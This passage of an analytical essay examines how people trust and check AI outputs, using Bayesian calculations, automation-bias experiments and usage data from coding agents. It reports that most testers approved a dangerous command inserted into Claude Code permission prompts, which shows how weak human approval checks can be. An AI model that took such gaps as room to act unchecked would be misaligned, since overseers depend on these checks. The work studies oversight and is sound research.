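Nguyen separates what trust is from how someone came to have it. His account makes trust a matter of not questioning, which seems to support the strong tension thesis, but a climber can decide to trust a rope, and so stop questioning it, because it has held so many times before. One training method for climbers who cannot stop worrying is to jump off a little above their last anchor point, over and over, until falling bores them. They may already have had excellent evidence that the rope would hold, but repetition turns that evidence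 into a confidence they no longer think about.

Questioning one claim does not end this kind of trust either. Nguyen imagines trusting a friend on all film trivia, then having good reason to think the friend is wrong about the casting of one film. He would question that claim and still accept the others, because his trust is a general disposition, which allows occasional exceptions. He would lose that trust only if he started questioning everything the friend says about films.

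Checking and trusting can therefore alternate. A person checks the AI at first and, if the checks go well, develops a settled willingness not to check. An occasional later check can test and renew that willingness. This account fits the causal reading of the claim that people construct trust through verification. It conflicts with the constitutive reading, on which the checking is the trust, because here trust begins roughly when regular checking stops.

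By Nguyen's definition, someone who has settled into not questioning a tool tends to dismiss the ordinary doubts that might prompt another check. Strong evidence can still overcome this tendency, but a wrong reference produces no evidence if nobody opens it. The prompt to renew the trust therefore has to come from somewhere else, such as a public failure, a colleague's complaint or a rule about when to check, and Nguyen's account does not include one.

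A rope also does only one thing, and a climber can see at least some of the wear on it. Nguyen himself warns that the workings of Google Search might change without its users knowing, which would change part of their thinking too. The same could happen with a chatbot, and because people ask it for so many different things, good references on one subject may not be a reason to stop questioning it on another.

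Some people never settle, such as the researchers in Gautam and Choi's study who had to keep re-establishing their trust. On this account, most of them had probably not come to trust the tools, at least for the tasks they kept checking. They need not have distrusted the tools either, because Nguyen follows the philosopher Katherine Hawley in recognising a third, neutral state. He trusts the pavement and distrusts icy ground, but on an ordinary hiking path he walks without worrying until he meets a bumpy patch, and then he looks. Many chatbot users may be similarly neutral, checking when something seems odd and otherwise reading on.

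### Asking chatbot users directly

If checking excluded trust, people who check more should report less trust. *Verification Without Distrust* (Aung Pyae, 2026) tested this with an online survey of 153 people, most of them frequent chatbot users. Participants rated their agreement, on a five-point scale, with "I generally trust the chatbot's answers" and "Before I act on chatbot information, I double-check it". Of the participants, 67.3% agreed that they double-check and 36.6% agreed that they trust the answers. The correlation between the two ratings was .01, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 means that more trust always went with less checking. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from −.15 to .17.

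The written answers are consistent with this. One participant reported usually trusting the chatbot when it had all the necessary data, and added, "However, i always check the response." Pyae interprets checking as having become a routine, like proofreading, that people carry out whatever they think of the chatbot. On this view, trust is an attitude that builds up over months, while people check responses during use, out of habit and because the interface makes it easy.

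These numbers are less reliable because five participants gave the same answer to all ten rating questions, as people do when they click through a survey without reading it. Someone who picks "strongly agree" every time scores high on both trust and checking, which pushes the correlation upwards. Without those five, the correlation fell to −.12, or −.15 when calculated from only the rank order of the answers. Neither result is statistically significant, but both are in the direction the tension thesis predicts. Even if −.15 were the true correlation, trust would account for only about 2% of the variation in checking.

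A single question also measures each attitude only roughly, and random error in the answers makes any correlation look weaker than it is. If, for illustration, half of the variation in the answers to each question were noise, the underlying correlation would be about twice the observed one, and the lower end of the interval would be around −.30, or around −.56 without the five uniform responders. Pyae recognises that noise weakens correlations, but still concludes that the interval rules out a moderate negative relationship. That is true of the answers to these two questions, but not necessarily of trust and checking themselves.

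The participants were also an unusual group. Pyae recruited them through technology-oriented online communities. Seventy percent were students, more than half were aged 18 to 24, and three quarters came from computing or engineering. Students are often told to double-check chatbots, and some may have reported the habit because they knew they should have it.

Both questions were also general, whereas the tension theses are about particular tasks. When asked what they always verify, 68.0% of participants named factual content and 36.6% named creative ideas. Someone who trusts a chatbot to suggest titles but checks the dates it gives could agree with both statements without trusting and checking the same thing. People who use chatbots for more important work might also trust them more and check them more, which could hide a negative relationship between trust and checking within each kind of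 work.

The survey is evidence against the expectation that users who trust chatbots don't check them. It can't show whether the participant who usually trusts the chatbot and always checks it is right to call that attitude trust. Under Lee and See's definition the participant's statement is consistent, since a person can expect a tool to help and still check its work. Nguyen would say that this person relies on the chatbot, perhaps happily, but does not yet trust it.

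## How much trust do successful checks justify?

A user whose checks keep finding no errors has to decide when she has checked enough. She can get a fairly exact answer from probability theory if she makes some assumptions, but most of the difficulty comes from those assumptions.

### What twenty clean checks prove

Suppose the researcher with the citation tool opens twenty references and every one supports its claim. Assume for now that she finds every error in the references she checks, and that the tool has one fixed error rate for all references. She starts with a uniform prior, meaning she treats every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally probable. By Bayes' rule, the expected error rate is then the number of errors found plus one, divided by the number of checks plus two. Before any check it is 1/2, and after 20 clean checks it is 1/22, or about 4.5%.

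That figure is her best estimate of the chance that the next reference is wrong, but the true rate could be much higher. A tool that gets 13.9% of references wrong, about one in seven, still has a 5% chance of passing 20 checks in a row, so she cannot exclude a rate that high at the usual 95% confidence level. The highest rate she cannot exclude is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean checks, so she would need about 300 clean checks to bring it down to 1%.

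Now she checks a twenty-first reference. If it is right, the expected error rate falls from 4.5% to 1/23, or 4.3%. If it is wrong, the rate rises to 2/23, or 8.7%. A failure moves her estimate 21 times as far as a success because she already expected a success. So people who gain trust slowly and lose it abruptly are not necessarily overreacting. This asymmetry holds only when most checks have succeeded. If half of her checks had failed, a success and a failure would move the estimate equally far.

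The expected error rate also depends on her starting belief. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) gives the general form of the rule, which treats a starting belief as a number of imaginary earlier checks. The uniform prior amounts to two, one passed and one failed, which is pessimistic for a tool with a good reputation. Someone who starts out expecting 10% errors, as firmly as if she had already seen one error in ten checks, would expect 1/30, or 3.3%, after 20 clean checks. The 13.9% limit does not change, because it depends only on the actual checks.

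### Weak checks

Few real checks are perfect. Suppose the researcher only confirms that each paper exists, and that this catches 60% of the errors. A clean result could then mean either a good reference or a missed error. After 20 clean checks, she cannot exclude an error rate as high as about 23%, and her expected rate is 7.6%, compared with 4.5% if the checks were perfect.

| Clean checks | Expected error rate, perfect checks | Highest rate not excluded (95%), perfect checks | Highest rate not excluded (95%), checks that find 60% of errors |
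|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.3% | 45% | 75% |
| 20 | 4.5% | 13.9% | 23% |
| 59 | 1.6% | 5.0% | 8.3% |
| 300 | 0.3% | 1.0% | 1.7% |

If a check catches only one in five errors, an error rate of up to about 70% is still plausible after 20 clean results. If it can't catch any, a user's estimate would stay at 50% however often she repeated the check, though she might well feel more confident each time.

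She usually doesn't know her detection rate either. She can estimate it by occasionally running a thorough check on something she has already checked quickly and seeing what the quick check missed. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) formalizes a version of this problem, with several imperfect ways of checking an answer that take few resources and one that takes more but is always right. An algorithm chooses among the imperfect checks for each answer and learns which to choose from the results of the reliable one. It is designed to keep both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers below set limits. Wrong rejections matter for people too, because a hasty check can reject a good reference, which the arithmetic above ignores.

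### When one more check pays

If the researcher uses an output without checking it, her expected loss is the probability of an error, p, times what an error costs, L. If she checks it first, she pays the cost of the check, c, and still suffers the errors that she misses. With a detection rate of d, checking is the cheaper course when

p × d × L > c

In words, the error probability times the detection rate times the loss avoided must exceed the cost of checking.

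Suppose a check takes 10 minutes and catches every error, and a missed error takes 600 minutes to fix, perhaps because she would have to correct a published article. Checking saves time on average as long as the expected error rate is above 10/600, or 1/60. With the uniform prior, her expected error rate falls to 1/60 after 58 clean checks, when the next check would save as much time on average as it takes. If she makes that one as well and it is clean, she stops after 59. She still can't exclude an error rate of about 5%, and at that rate each unchecked reference would lose her 30 minutes on average, three times as long as a check takes.

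If an error wastes only 60 minutes, the threshold is 1/6 and the same user stops after 5 clean checks, when she cannot exclude an error rate of 45%. A tool that is wrong 30% of the time passes five checks about one time in six. If she then used its output unchecked, she would lose 18 minutes per item on average, while checking would take 10.

Judged one output at a time, stopping is still the right decision given what she knows. But in both examples, under the uniform prior, there is roughly a one in three chance that the true error rate is above the threshold, in which case she should have kept checking.

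The rule needs some adjusting for real work. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), which models a worker who can hand a task to an AI and then choose how closely to check the result, includes the cost of redoing the work when a check finds an error. If the researcher needs 60 minutes to replace a bad reference, catching a 600-minute error saves her 540, and her threshold rises slightly, to 1/54. The same model makes checking a matter of degree. Light checks catch the obvious errors, and deeper ones, such as recomputing a result or consulting an expert, cost more and more. So the rule applies separately to each further step. Suppose two minutes' work finds 40% of the errors and another eight minutes finds the rest. With errors at 600 minutes, the quick look pays down to an error rate of 1/120, while the longer one stops paying at 1/45. (Tools that make checks cheaper lower both thresholds.)

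Low stakes also make the starting belief matter much more. Someone who starts out expecting 10% of outputs to contain an error, and who loses 60 minutes to each error, expects to lose 6 minutes per unchecked output. A check takes 10 minutes, so by this rule she never checks at all.

### Whoever stops checking stops learning

Checking an output can catch an error in it, and it also improves the user's estimate of how often the tool is wrong. The rule counts only the first benefit. Once the user stops checking, her estimate doesn't change unless an error happens to surface, even if the tool is much worse than she thinks or gets worse later.

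People can also give up on a tool too early. A tool that is right 90% of the time has a one-in-ten chance of failing its first check. After that failure, a user who started from the uniform prior would expect two errors in every three outputs. If she then drops the tool, she will never see the nine correct answers it gives, on average, for each wrong one.

A user with thousands of outputs ahead of her should therefore check for longer than the rule suggests, but one who is nearly finished need not. A check is worth making only if its result could change a later decision. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026), language models, instead of people, can pay to test one of two collaborators before relying on them. Not testing was the best choice in 32 of 74 scenarios. In 17 scenarios, even a free test would not have lowered later costs. In others, skipping the test saved money immediately but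 gave up information that would have improved later choices. The models often tested when they shouldn't have, and 107 of the 108 unnecessary tests were of the collaborator that was not going to change.

Random spot checks are the usual way out of the trap, and near the stopping point they take little extra time. In the 60-minute example, a sixth check takes 10 minutes and saves an expected 8.6 (60 divided by 7), a net loss of 1.4 minutes. Suppose she then checks one random output in ten, and the tool is wrong 30% of the time. She will find an error after about 33 outputs on average. If the first spot check fails, her expected error rate rises to 2/8, or 25%, and under the rule she goes back to checking everything until five more outputs have passed. A failed spot check is the sort of prompt to resume checking that was missing from Nguyen's account of trust as not questioning.

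She has to randomly choose which references to check. If she checks only the ones that look doubtful, she learns how often those are wrong but misses the errors in references that look fine.

Spot checks do much less for rare, serious errors. At an error rate of 5%, checking one output in ten finds the first error after 200 outputs on average, by which time about nine others have got through. If each error loses her 600 minutes, those nine lose her 5,400, while checking all 200 outputs would have taken 2,000. When a single error is very serious, she needs either to check a much larger share of outputs or to have some other grounds for trust.

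### What breaks the inference

All of this assumes that the checked outputs are a fair sample of the ones she will rely on. That assumption fails when people check what is easy to check. Suppose four-fifths of the researcher's requests concern famous papers, where the tool is wrong 1% of the time, and one-fifth concern a small specialism, where it is wrong 40% of the time. Overall it is wrong 8.8% of the time. If she checks 20 references to famous papers, there is an 82% chance that all of them pass, compared with 16% if she picks the 20 at random from all her requests.

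A change of task also weakens the evidence from past checks, and people seem to notice this only partly. In an experiment by Biswas and colleagues on grammar, travel planning and images, participants carried beliefs about the AI from one task to the next, although its accuracy differed widely between them. A belief 10 points higher at the end of one task was associated with a starting belief 3 to 4 points higher in the next. Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset between tasks as the rational benchmark. That seems too strict for real systems, since a model that does well on one kind of question is often better than average on others. But the carried-over belief should count for only as much as a few checks, so that a handful of real checks on the new task can outweigh it.

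The third break is a change in the system itself. Updates to commercial models can be large, and a user's record of past checks is little help in judging what an update changed. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gives models a broad set of factual questions and reports a "hallucination rate", which is how often each model guesses when it does not know the answer. In October 2026, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for the later Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

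These are shares of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, so they aren't error rates. Error rates can be worked out from the Artificial Analysis score for the test, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 and was right on 58% of questions. It was wrong on about 5% and declined the rest, so about 7% of the answers it did give were wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48, which implies that it was right on about 65% and wrong on about 17%. It got more questions right than Gemini, but roughly a fifth of its answers were wrong. The questions are hard, and both error rates would presumably be much lower in everyday use.

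Checking questions that both models can answer will not distinguish them, however many checks a user makes. The models differ most in how often they guess when they can't answer correctly, and a user who has checked only easy questions has no evidence about that. Newer versions do not always guess less. GPT-6.2 Astra scores higher than GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's overall index but guesses more often, and the same is true of Gemini 4 Carbon compared with Argon. Some newer versions do improve. In September, on an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra's guessing rate was 51%, compared with 92% for its predecessor.

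An update can also change the kind of errors a model makes. GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model, scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a test of questions about code, because it was more likely to leave out key facts. Someone who had learned to check each statement in its answers would not notice the missing facts.

After an update, the user can keep part of her record by counting old checks for less. If she counts 59 clean checks on the old version as ten on the new one, her expected error rate is 1/12, or 8.3%, and in the 600-minute example she has 49 more to do. The size of the discount is a matter of judgement. She may also not know which model she is using. GitHub's Copilot Fusion, a coding tool released in October 2026, divides work between Anthropic and OpenAI models, so one person's record with it covers a mixture. In one laboratory study, people adapted poorly to a mixture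 of aids. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, had students sort shapes with automated suggestions. The aids' reliability affected the students' performance less when aids of different reliability appeared in random order than when each aid had its own session.

### Do people update like this?

Psychologists and engineers have built models of trust on the same arithmetic. The uniform prior is a beta distribution, and updating a beta distribution on passes and failures always gives another beta distribution. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe a person's trust with two running totals, one for successes and one for failures. Each success adds a weight to the first total, and each failure adds a separate weight to the second. Predicted trust is the success total divided by the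 sum of both. If both weights are 1 and both totals start at 1, the model reproduces the researcher's counting exactly, but Guo and Yang estimate the weights and starting totals for each person.

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who steered four simulated drones while watching for threats that the drones flagged with 70%, 80% or 90% reliability. Participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's typical error in predicting those ratings was 0.072, against 0.101 for a time-series model that Lee and Moray published in 1992 and 0.139 for a later model called Optimo. This is a good fit, but the model was given each person's first ten ratings and then every tenth one. When it was given only every twenty-fifth, the error rose to 0.085. Guo and Yang also limited the rival models to the drones' performance history, although the original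 Optimo uses the person's actions as well.

Most participants gave failures more weight than successes, beyond the asymmetry that plain counting produces. Guo and Yang illustrate the model with weights of 20 for a success and 50 for a failure, which make trust in a system that is right 90% of the time settle at 78% in the long run. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues review studies finding that people often underestimate the reliability of imperfect aids. But a trust rating is not quite an estimate of accuracy, and someone may reasonably rate her trust at 78 for a machine she believes is right 90% of the time.

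Giving failures extra weight is not always a bias. *Learning to Trust* (2026) fitted a different learning model to people using AIs that stated their confidence. People revised their general trust more after errors when the AI was overconfident, and more after correct answers when it was underconfident, so in each case they learned more from the more informative outcome. Counting successes and failures does not fully explain changes in trust, though. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) found that the same failure of an aid lowered trust more when the person's own final answer was also wrong.

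*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) uses a simpler model, in which the next level of trust is a linear function of the present level, with one line for successes and another for failures. In its data, people with higher trust lost more trust after a failure, which beta models also predict. But the linear model does not include how long someone has used the system, so two people with equal trust lose the same amount after a failure, even if one is on her fifth trial and the other on her five-hundredth. In a beta model the experienced person loses much less, which is closer to the drone data, where most people's trust varied early on and then settled.

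Not everyone's trust follows the model. Guo and Yang sorted their participants into "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust did follow it; "oscillators", whose trust fluctuated; and "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low however the drones performed. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) fitted a beta model to each person's trust in a threat detector and again found three types.

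The *Belief Update Gate* reanalysis is the closest test of whether people update their beliefs as Bayes' rule requires, and it covers the 7,200 trials of the experiment with grammar, travel and images. Participants did not change their stated belief about the AI's accuracy after 67.3% of trials. When they did, the ratio of their change to the Bayesian benchmark was 0.95, compared with 0.49 across all trials. So the finding that people revise at about half the proper rate partly reflects averaging many trials with no change and fewer with changes of about the right size. Biswas and colleagues warn against reading the 0.95 as near-perfect learning, since it excludes every trial on which participants did not change their belief.

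They also compared 18 models on 656 sequences of ten beliefs, one sequence for each participant and task. The model in which the person never updates fit best most often, on 233 sequences. Next came the model in which people react differently to good and bad news. Ten trials are few for telling such models apart, and when Biswas and colleagues simulated people who never update, their method identified the right model only 60% of the time. Some beliefs may also have changed too little for people to move the slider. But people who never changed their answer in all 30 trials were on average 30 points from the AI's actual accuracy at the end, as far off as when they began. Among those who changed it at least once, the average error fell from about 30 points to 21.

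## How do trust and checking change with experience?

People may check a system more or less often as they get used to it. Measuring this change requires a task that records every check, because stated beliefs about the system's accuracy, like those Biswas and colleagues collected, don't show how often people check.

### Counting clicks in a simulated spacecraft

Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology have run several experiments with such a task. The participant supervises the life-support system of a simulated space capsule, which automatically keeps oxygen, cabin pressure, temperature and other conditions within range until a fault occurs, such as a stuck valve or a failed sensor. An alarm then comes on, an automated aid names the fault, and the participant sends a repair order. If the order fits the real fault, the system returns to normal after 60 seconds; otherwise, the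 alarm stays on.

Participants can check whether the aid is right by looking at tank levels, flow meters and graphs, but each reading is hidden until they click on it and disappears after ten seconds. Simple faults take two readings to confirm, and harder ones take three or four. The hardest take two readings plus two test interventions in the system, because two faults look alike. Participants also have to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it pops up, so each reading takes time away from these tasks.

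The computer logs every click. For each fault, the researchers worked out in advance which readings a careful operator would need. They score checking as the share of those readings that the participant opened between the alarm and the first repair order, so someone who accepts the diagnosis at once scores 0 and someone who opens every necessary reading scores 1. The score doesn't rely on participants' memory or honesty, and opening irrelevant readings doesn't raise it. But it ignores the time that checking takes, so an operator who sensibly saved time by checking a very reliable aid less would still score as complacent.

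Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used this task in two experiments. In the first, 56 engineering students trained for four and a half hours and returned on another day for five 40-minute blocks, with six faults in each. Fourteen of them worked without help throughout. The others had an aid in the second, third and fourth blocks. The aid only gave a diagnosis to some participants, added a list of actions for others, and for the rest also carried out those actions once the participant agreed. The researchers warned everyone with an aid that it was very reliable but not perfect, and told them to check its diagnoses before acting. The aid diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly before it got one wrong.

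Over those 18 faults, participants opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not strictly necessary, while they still opened about 93.5% of the necessary ones. Manzey and colleagues see this as learning to check efficiently, which is what one would hope for. The main exception was the hardest faults, where participants whose aid did the repairs itself tended to open the readings but skip the test interventions.

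Eighteen of the 42 people with an aid (43%) followed its wrong diagnosis, and the version of the aid they had made no reliable difference. Of the 14 people without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

The aid was still useful. Participants who had it diagnosed nearly all the other faults correctly, compared with about 91% for the unaided group. Someone who followed the aid without opening any readings would have been right on 18 of 19 faults, or 95%. But close to half of the participants with the aid missed its one error, even though they had long training and a direct warning, and had opened nearly all the readings they needed to detect it.

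### Trust recovers, checking stays put

The second experiment varied the aid's record. Eighty-eight new students worked with the version that carries out the repairs. Half saw five correct diagnoses before a wrong one at the end, and the other half saw twenty. In each half, 22 people also saw the aid fail on the first fault. Participants rated their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale before each half-hour block and again at the end, among other questions that disguised the one about trust.

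Among people who saw 20 correct diagnoses and no early failure, trust started high, rose over the first three blocks, and fell after the wrong diagnosis to slightly below where it had started. Among those whose aid failed at the start, trust dropped at once and was still low after five correct diagnoses. It then climbed slowly but never reached the other group's level, and the second failure lowered it less than the first. Manzey and colleagues estimate that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for the one early failure. Bayes' rule also predicts an asymmetry in this direction.

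Although trust rose in both groups, checking did not change reliably over the four blocks. The people with an early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, and the others opened 92.0%.

Manzey and colleagues expected a loop in which correct diagnoses raise trust, higher trust leads people to check less, and they check even less when nothing bad happens. Trust ratings did rise with correct diagnoses, but people's clicks showed no matching drop in checking, at least not within two hours. A longer run of correct diagnoses didn't lead to more errors at the end either. Six of 44 people followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and five of 44 did after twenty.

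Seeing the aid fail early did seem to make people less likely to follow the wrong diagnosis. Two of the 44 people who had seen an early failure followed it, compared with nine of the 44 who had not. The difference is large but depends on very few people, and a split of three against eight would not have been statistically significant.

People also draw narrow lessons from failures. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 students and analysed the data from 23. During training, half of the students used an aid that raised no alarm for two of ten faults, while the rest were only told that failures might occur. In the test, those who had experienced missed alarms looked at the readings more often in quiet periods, about 19 times a minute against 14. When the aid first missed a fault in the test, 18% of them failed to notice in time, compared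 with 80% of the others. Yet they checked the aid's *diagnoses* no more than the others did, and when it gave a wrong one, both groups followed it about equally often.

An earlier experiment with the same task had found the reverse. Participants whose aid gave wrong diagnoses in training went on to check its diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not watch the system more closely when no alarm was on. Lee and See call this specificity, and it is partly a success, because people learned which function of the aid had failed. But they were no better prepared for a kind of failure they hadn't met. Similarly, a researcher who has caught the citation tool inventing references may become very careful about checking whether papers exist but no more careful about checking whether they support her claim.

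The rate at which people followed the wrong diagnosis was 74% in the 2008 study of missed alarms (Manzey and colleagues later gave it as 75%) and 21% in another study from the same year. Participants in the 74% study had opened only 60% of the relevant readings on average, which probably explains part of the high rate. Both rates and the 43% come from small groups of students doing much the same task, and none of them is a good guide to how often people in general would make the mistake.

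### When a belief changes and behaviour doesn't

The early-failure group regained much of its trust without relaxing its checks, so attitudes can change without a change in behaviour. In the *Belief Update Gate* reanalysis, Biswas and colleagues separate three ways in which learning from an AI's record can fail. A result may not change the person's stated belief, it may shift the belief in the right direction but too little, or the belief may change while the person relies on the AI as before.

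Their data bear mostly on the first two. People left their stated belief unchanged in about two-thirds of trials. They were more likely to move the slider when a result was further from what they expected, and they moved it more often in the first three trials of a task (about 37% of the time) than in later ones (around 30%). Some of what looks like stubbornness may therefore be people ignoring results that gave them little new information. Someone who already expects the AI to be right nine times in ten has little reason to move the slider after another right answer. That can't be the whole explanation, because participants who never moved it in 30 trials had seen results just as surprising as everyone else's.

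The third kind of breakdown is harder to study, and Biswas and colleagues identify it but don't model it. In the original experiment, the link between participants' belief that the AI was accurate and their willingness to let it decide was strongest in grammar, weaker in travel planning and weakest for questions about images, where they were already delegating a lot. So people's beliefs may have less influence on what they do once they routinely delegate most decisions.

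These distinctions matter because each breakdown needs a different remedy. Showing someone more of the AI's errors may help if she hasn't noticed that it makes them, but it won't do much if she already knows the AI is unreliable on a task and accepts its answers anyway.

### Three routes to the same error

Incomplete checking explains some cases of people following a wrong diagnosis, but not all. In the 2008 study of missed alarms, 80% of those who made the mistake had checked incompletely. In the first 2012 experiment, only 7 of the 18 people who followed the wrong diagnosis had left out a necessary reading. The other 11 had opened everything that contradicted the aid.

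In the click log, people who missed the aid's error and people who caught it spent about the same time on each reading while the aid was right. When the aid was wrong, those who caught the error slowed down sharply, as people do when they notice a discrepancy, while those who missed it kept their usual pace.

Manzey and colleagues followed this up in the second experiment by stopping the simulation as soon as a participant had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis. They then asked what the aid had diagnosed, which readings the participant had opened and what those readings had shown. Of the 11 people who had followed the wrong diagnosis, six had not completed the check. One had opened every reading and correctly reported all the contrary evidence, but had still followed the aid and could not clearly explain why. This is discounting, the classic form of automation bias, in which a person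 notices the conflict but follows the aid anyway.

The remaining four had opened every necessary reading but could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of them said the nitrogen flow was standard, which it would have been if the aid had been right, but it was much lower. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". Of the 77 people who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only four had similar gaps in their memory.

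Four people is a small number, and a question asked afterwards tests memory as well as attention. A participant might have read the low flow correctly, discounted it because she decided the aid must know better, and then remembered the number that fitted her decision. The steady pace in the first experiment is some evidence against this, since weighing a contradiction should take time. The log would have recorded a perfect check whether she discounted the reading or failed to take it in.

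The scoring method can therefore use a missing click to prove that a person did not verify the diagnosis, but it cannot prove that she did, because a complete set of clicks shows only that the evidence was on her screen for a few seconds. Similarly, the researcher with the citation tool may open all five papers but verify only four references, if she closes the fifth after seeing a title from the right field and an abstract with the right vocabulary.

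The experiments also limit how often these complete checks could have caught an error. In the first, 24 people rejected the wrong diagnosis, and 11 accepted it after opening everything necessary. Even if all 24 had checked completely, complete checks caught the error in only 24 of 35 cases, or 69%, although the readings unequivocally contradicted the aid. The same reasoning gives at most 77 of 82, or 94%, in the second experiment. At a detection rate of 69%, the error rate could still be as high as 20% after twenty clean checks, compared with 14% if the checks were perfect, and a person who has stopped paying attention will usually assume hers were.

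### Six months with ChatGPT

Laboratory studies use a few hours to represent changes that take months or years on the job, as Manzey and colleagues acknowledge. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 respondents. Daily use of AI rose from 52% to 96%. The share who said they use AI for difficult problems was 52.4%, 52.8% and 73.9% across the three surveys. The share who felt able to check whether the solution to a difficult problem was correct rose from 85.7% to 91.4%, then fell to 68.1%. The share who thought they could solve such a problem on their own fell from 90% to 73%.

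Hümmer and colleagues conclude that getting an answer has become easy and the hard part is now knowing whether it is right. This is plausible, but their data support it only weakly. The respondents were volunteers who came and went between waves, so the groups differ in more than experience. For instance, students made up 43% of the first wave and 61% of the third. From the first wave to the last, confidence fell from roughly 18 of 21 people to 15 of 22, and AI use rose from 11 of 21 to 17 of 23. Differences of that size between such small groups could easily be due to chance, and confidence rose before it fell.

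If the drop is real, it could mean that people lost the ability to check, or that they had overrated that ability before and now judge it more accurately. The survey can't distinguish between these because it recorded only how able people felt. The Berlin work offers a little evidence on the first possibility. In the last block of the first 2012 experiment, everyone worked without an aid again, and the people who had used one diagnosed faults faster than at the start. But those whose aid had also carried out the repairs got slightly worse at keeping the oxygen in range by hand, while the other aided groups improved. Perhaps diagnostic skill survived because checking a diagnosis uses much the same knowledge as making one. If so, people who have stopped checking are the most at risk of losing the ability to do it.

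The survey also gave respondents four mathematical problems. On the hardest, which asked them to maximise a profit within constraints, 47.8% of the third wave answered correctly, while 93.8% expressed confidence that the answer was correct. The gap is wide, though the two figures may not cover the same people, because only those who used ChatGPT for a problem were asked to rate its solution. Many respondents seem to have doubted their ability to check hard problems in general but still accepted the particular solution they received.

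Their usual way of working may not have helped. By the third wave, the most common sequence for harder problems was to think, search the internet, ask ChatGPT and then process the result further, which 39% chose, up from 14%. Because the search comes before the AI's answer, any check of that answer has to happen during the further processing, which is unspecified. About 70% also said they used AI to check correctness, up from 52%. This is one of the weaker kinds of check if the material came from an AI in the first place.

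### Approving what an agent does

AI agents that write software have produced a much larger record of whether people check AI's work. An agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code edits files and runs commands on the user's computer, and in its cautious setting it asks permission before each action. Each request gives the user a chance to make a small check, and the company can count the answers.

Claude Code users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. Giri and Raina's *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (2026) reports almost the same approval rate, 97.1%, from a week of sessions with Amazon's coding agent. In that week, 13.4%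 of sessions started with every tool trusted in advance.

In a study that Anthropic published in February 2026, as reported by Blockchain News, new users of Claude Code let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of their sessions. By the time they had completed 750 sessions, the figure was above 40%. The time the agent worked alone also rose smoothly across model releases, whereas one would expect jumps if users were only responding to better models.

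Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. They may have switched to a better form of supervision, watching the work as a whole and stepping in when it went wrong. The Decoder thought the difference was too small to mean much. The difference could also arise because users who get a prompt before every action can stop the agent by saying no, while users who have turned the prompts off have to interrupt it.

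The move to automatic approval could have other explanations. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints Anthropic's own text, notes that manual approval is the default, so part of the change may be people finding a setting they already wanted. People who had bad early experiences with the product are also likely to have left before reaching 750 sessions, so those who remain may have trusted it more from the start.

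People who approve 97% of commands may still be checking them, since 97% of the commands may be harmless. To find out whether they are checking, someone has to insert a command that they ought to refuse, much as the Berlin researchers inserted a wrong diagnosis. Anthropic ran this test on 1,053 paid professional testers, replacing the real command in one prompt with a clearly dangerous one partway through a coding session. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

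Anthropic was arguing for replacing these prompts with an automatic filter, so it stood to benefit from a poor result for human reviewers. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study rather than on their own projects, and people might read more carefully when their own files are at risk. Even allowing generously for that, the prompts were a very weak check.

### Calibration or habit?

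People who check an AI system less as they gain experience may be calibrating their trust or acting out of habit. Calibrated users check less only where the system has proved reliable, whereas habit leads people to check less because the routine has become familiar, whatever the stakes in a particular case.

These records show signs of calibration. The Berlin students dropped only the readings they didn't need. Claude Code users who approve nearly every command reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they clearly read some things. This figure somewhat overstates how carefully they check, since people also reject plans simply because they want something else. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a survey of 203 users of coding agents. Of the respondents who said they reviewed most or all of the agent's code carefully, 61% also said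 they often approved some kinds of action without close review. Checking the code but not every action makes sense if the main worry is faulty code, but much less sense if the agent might delete something while it works.

Approving commands without reading them could be rational. Suppose that reading a command takes ten seconds, that a careful reader always spots a dangerous one, and that approving a dangerous one destroys eight hours of work. Reading then saves time on average only if more than one command in 2,880 is dangerous. The falling refusal rate within Anthropic's sessions therefore doesn't prove that testers were approving mindlessly, since fifty harmless prompts are some evidence that the next will be harmless too. But fifty prompts are too few to show that the danger rate is as low as one in 2,880, and more than four in five testers approved the dangerous command even early in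 the session, when they had seen little of the agent's record.

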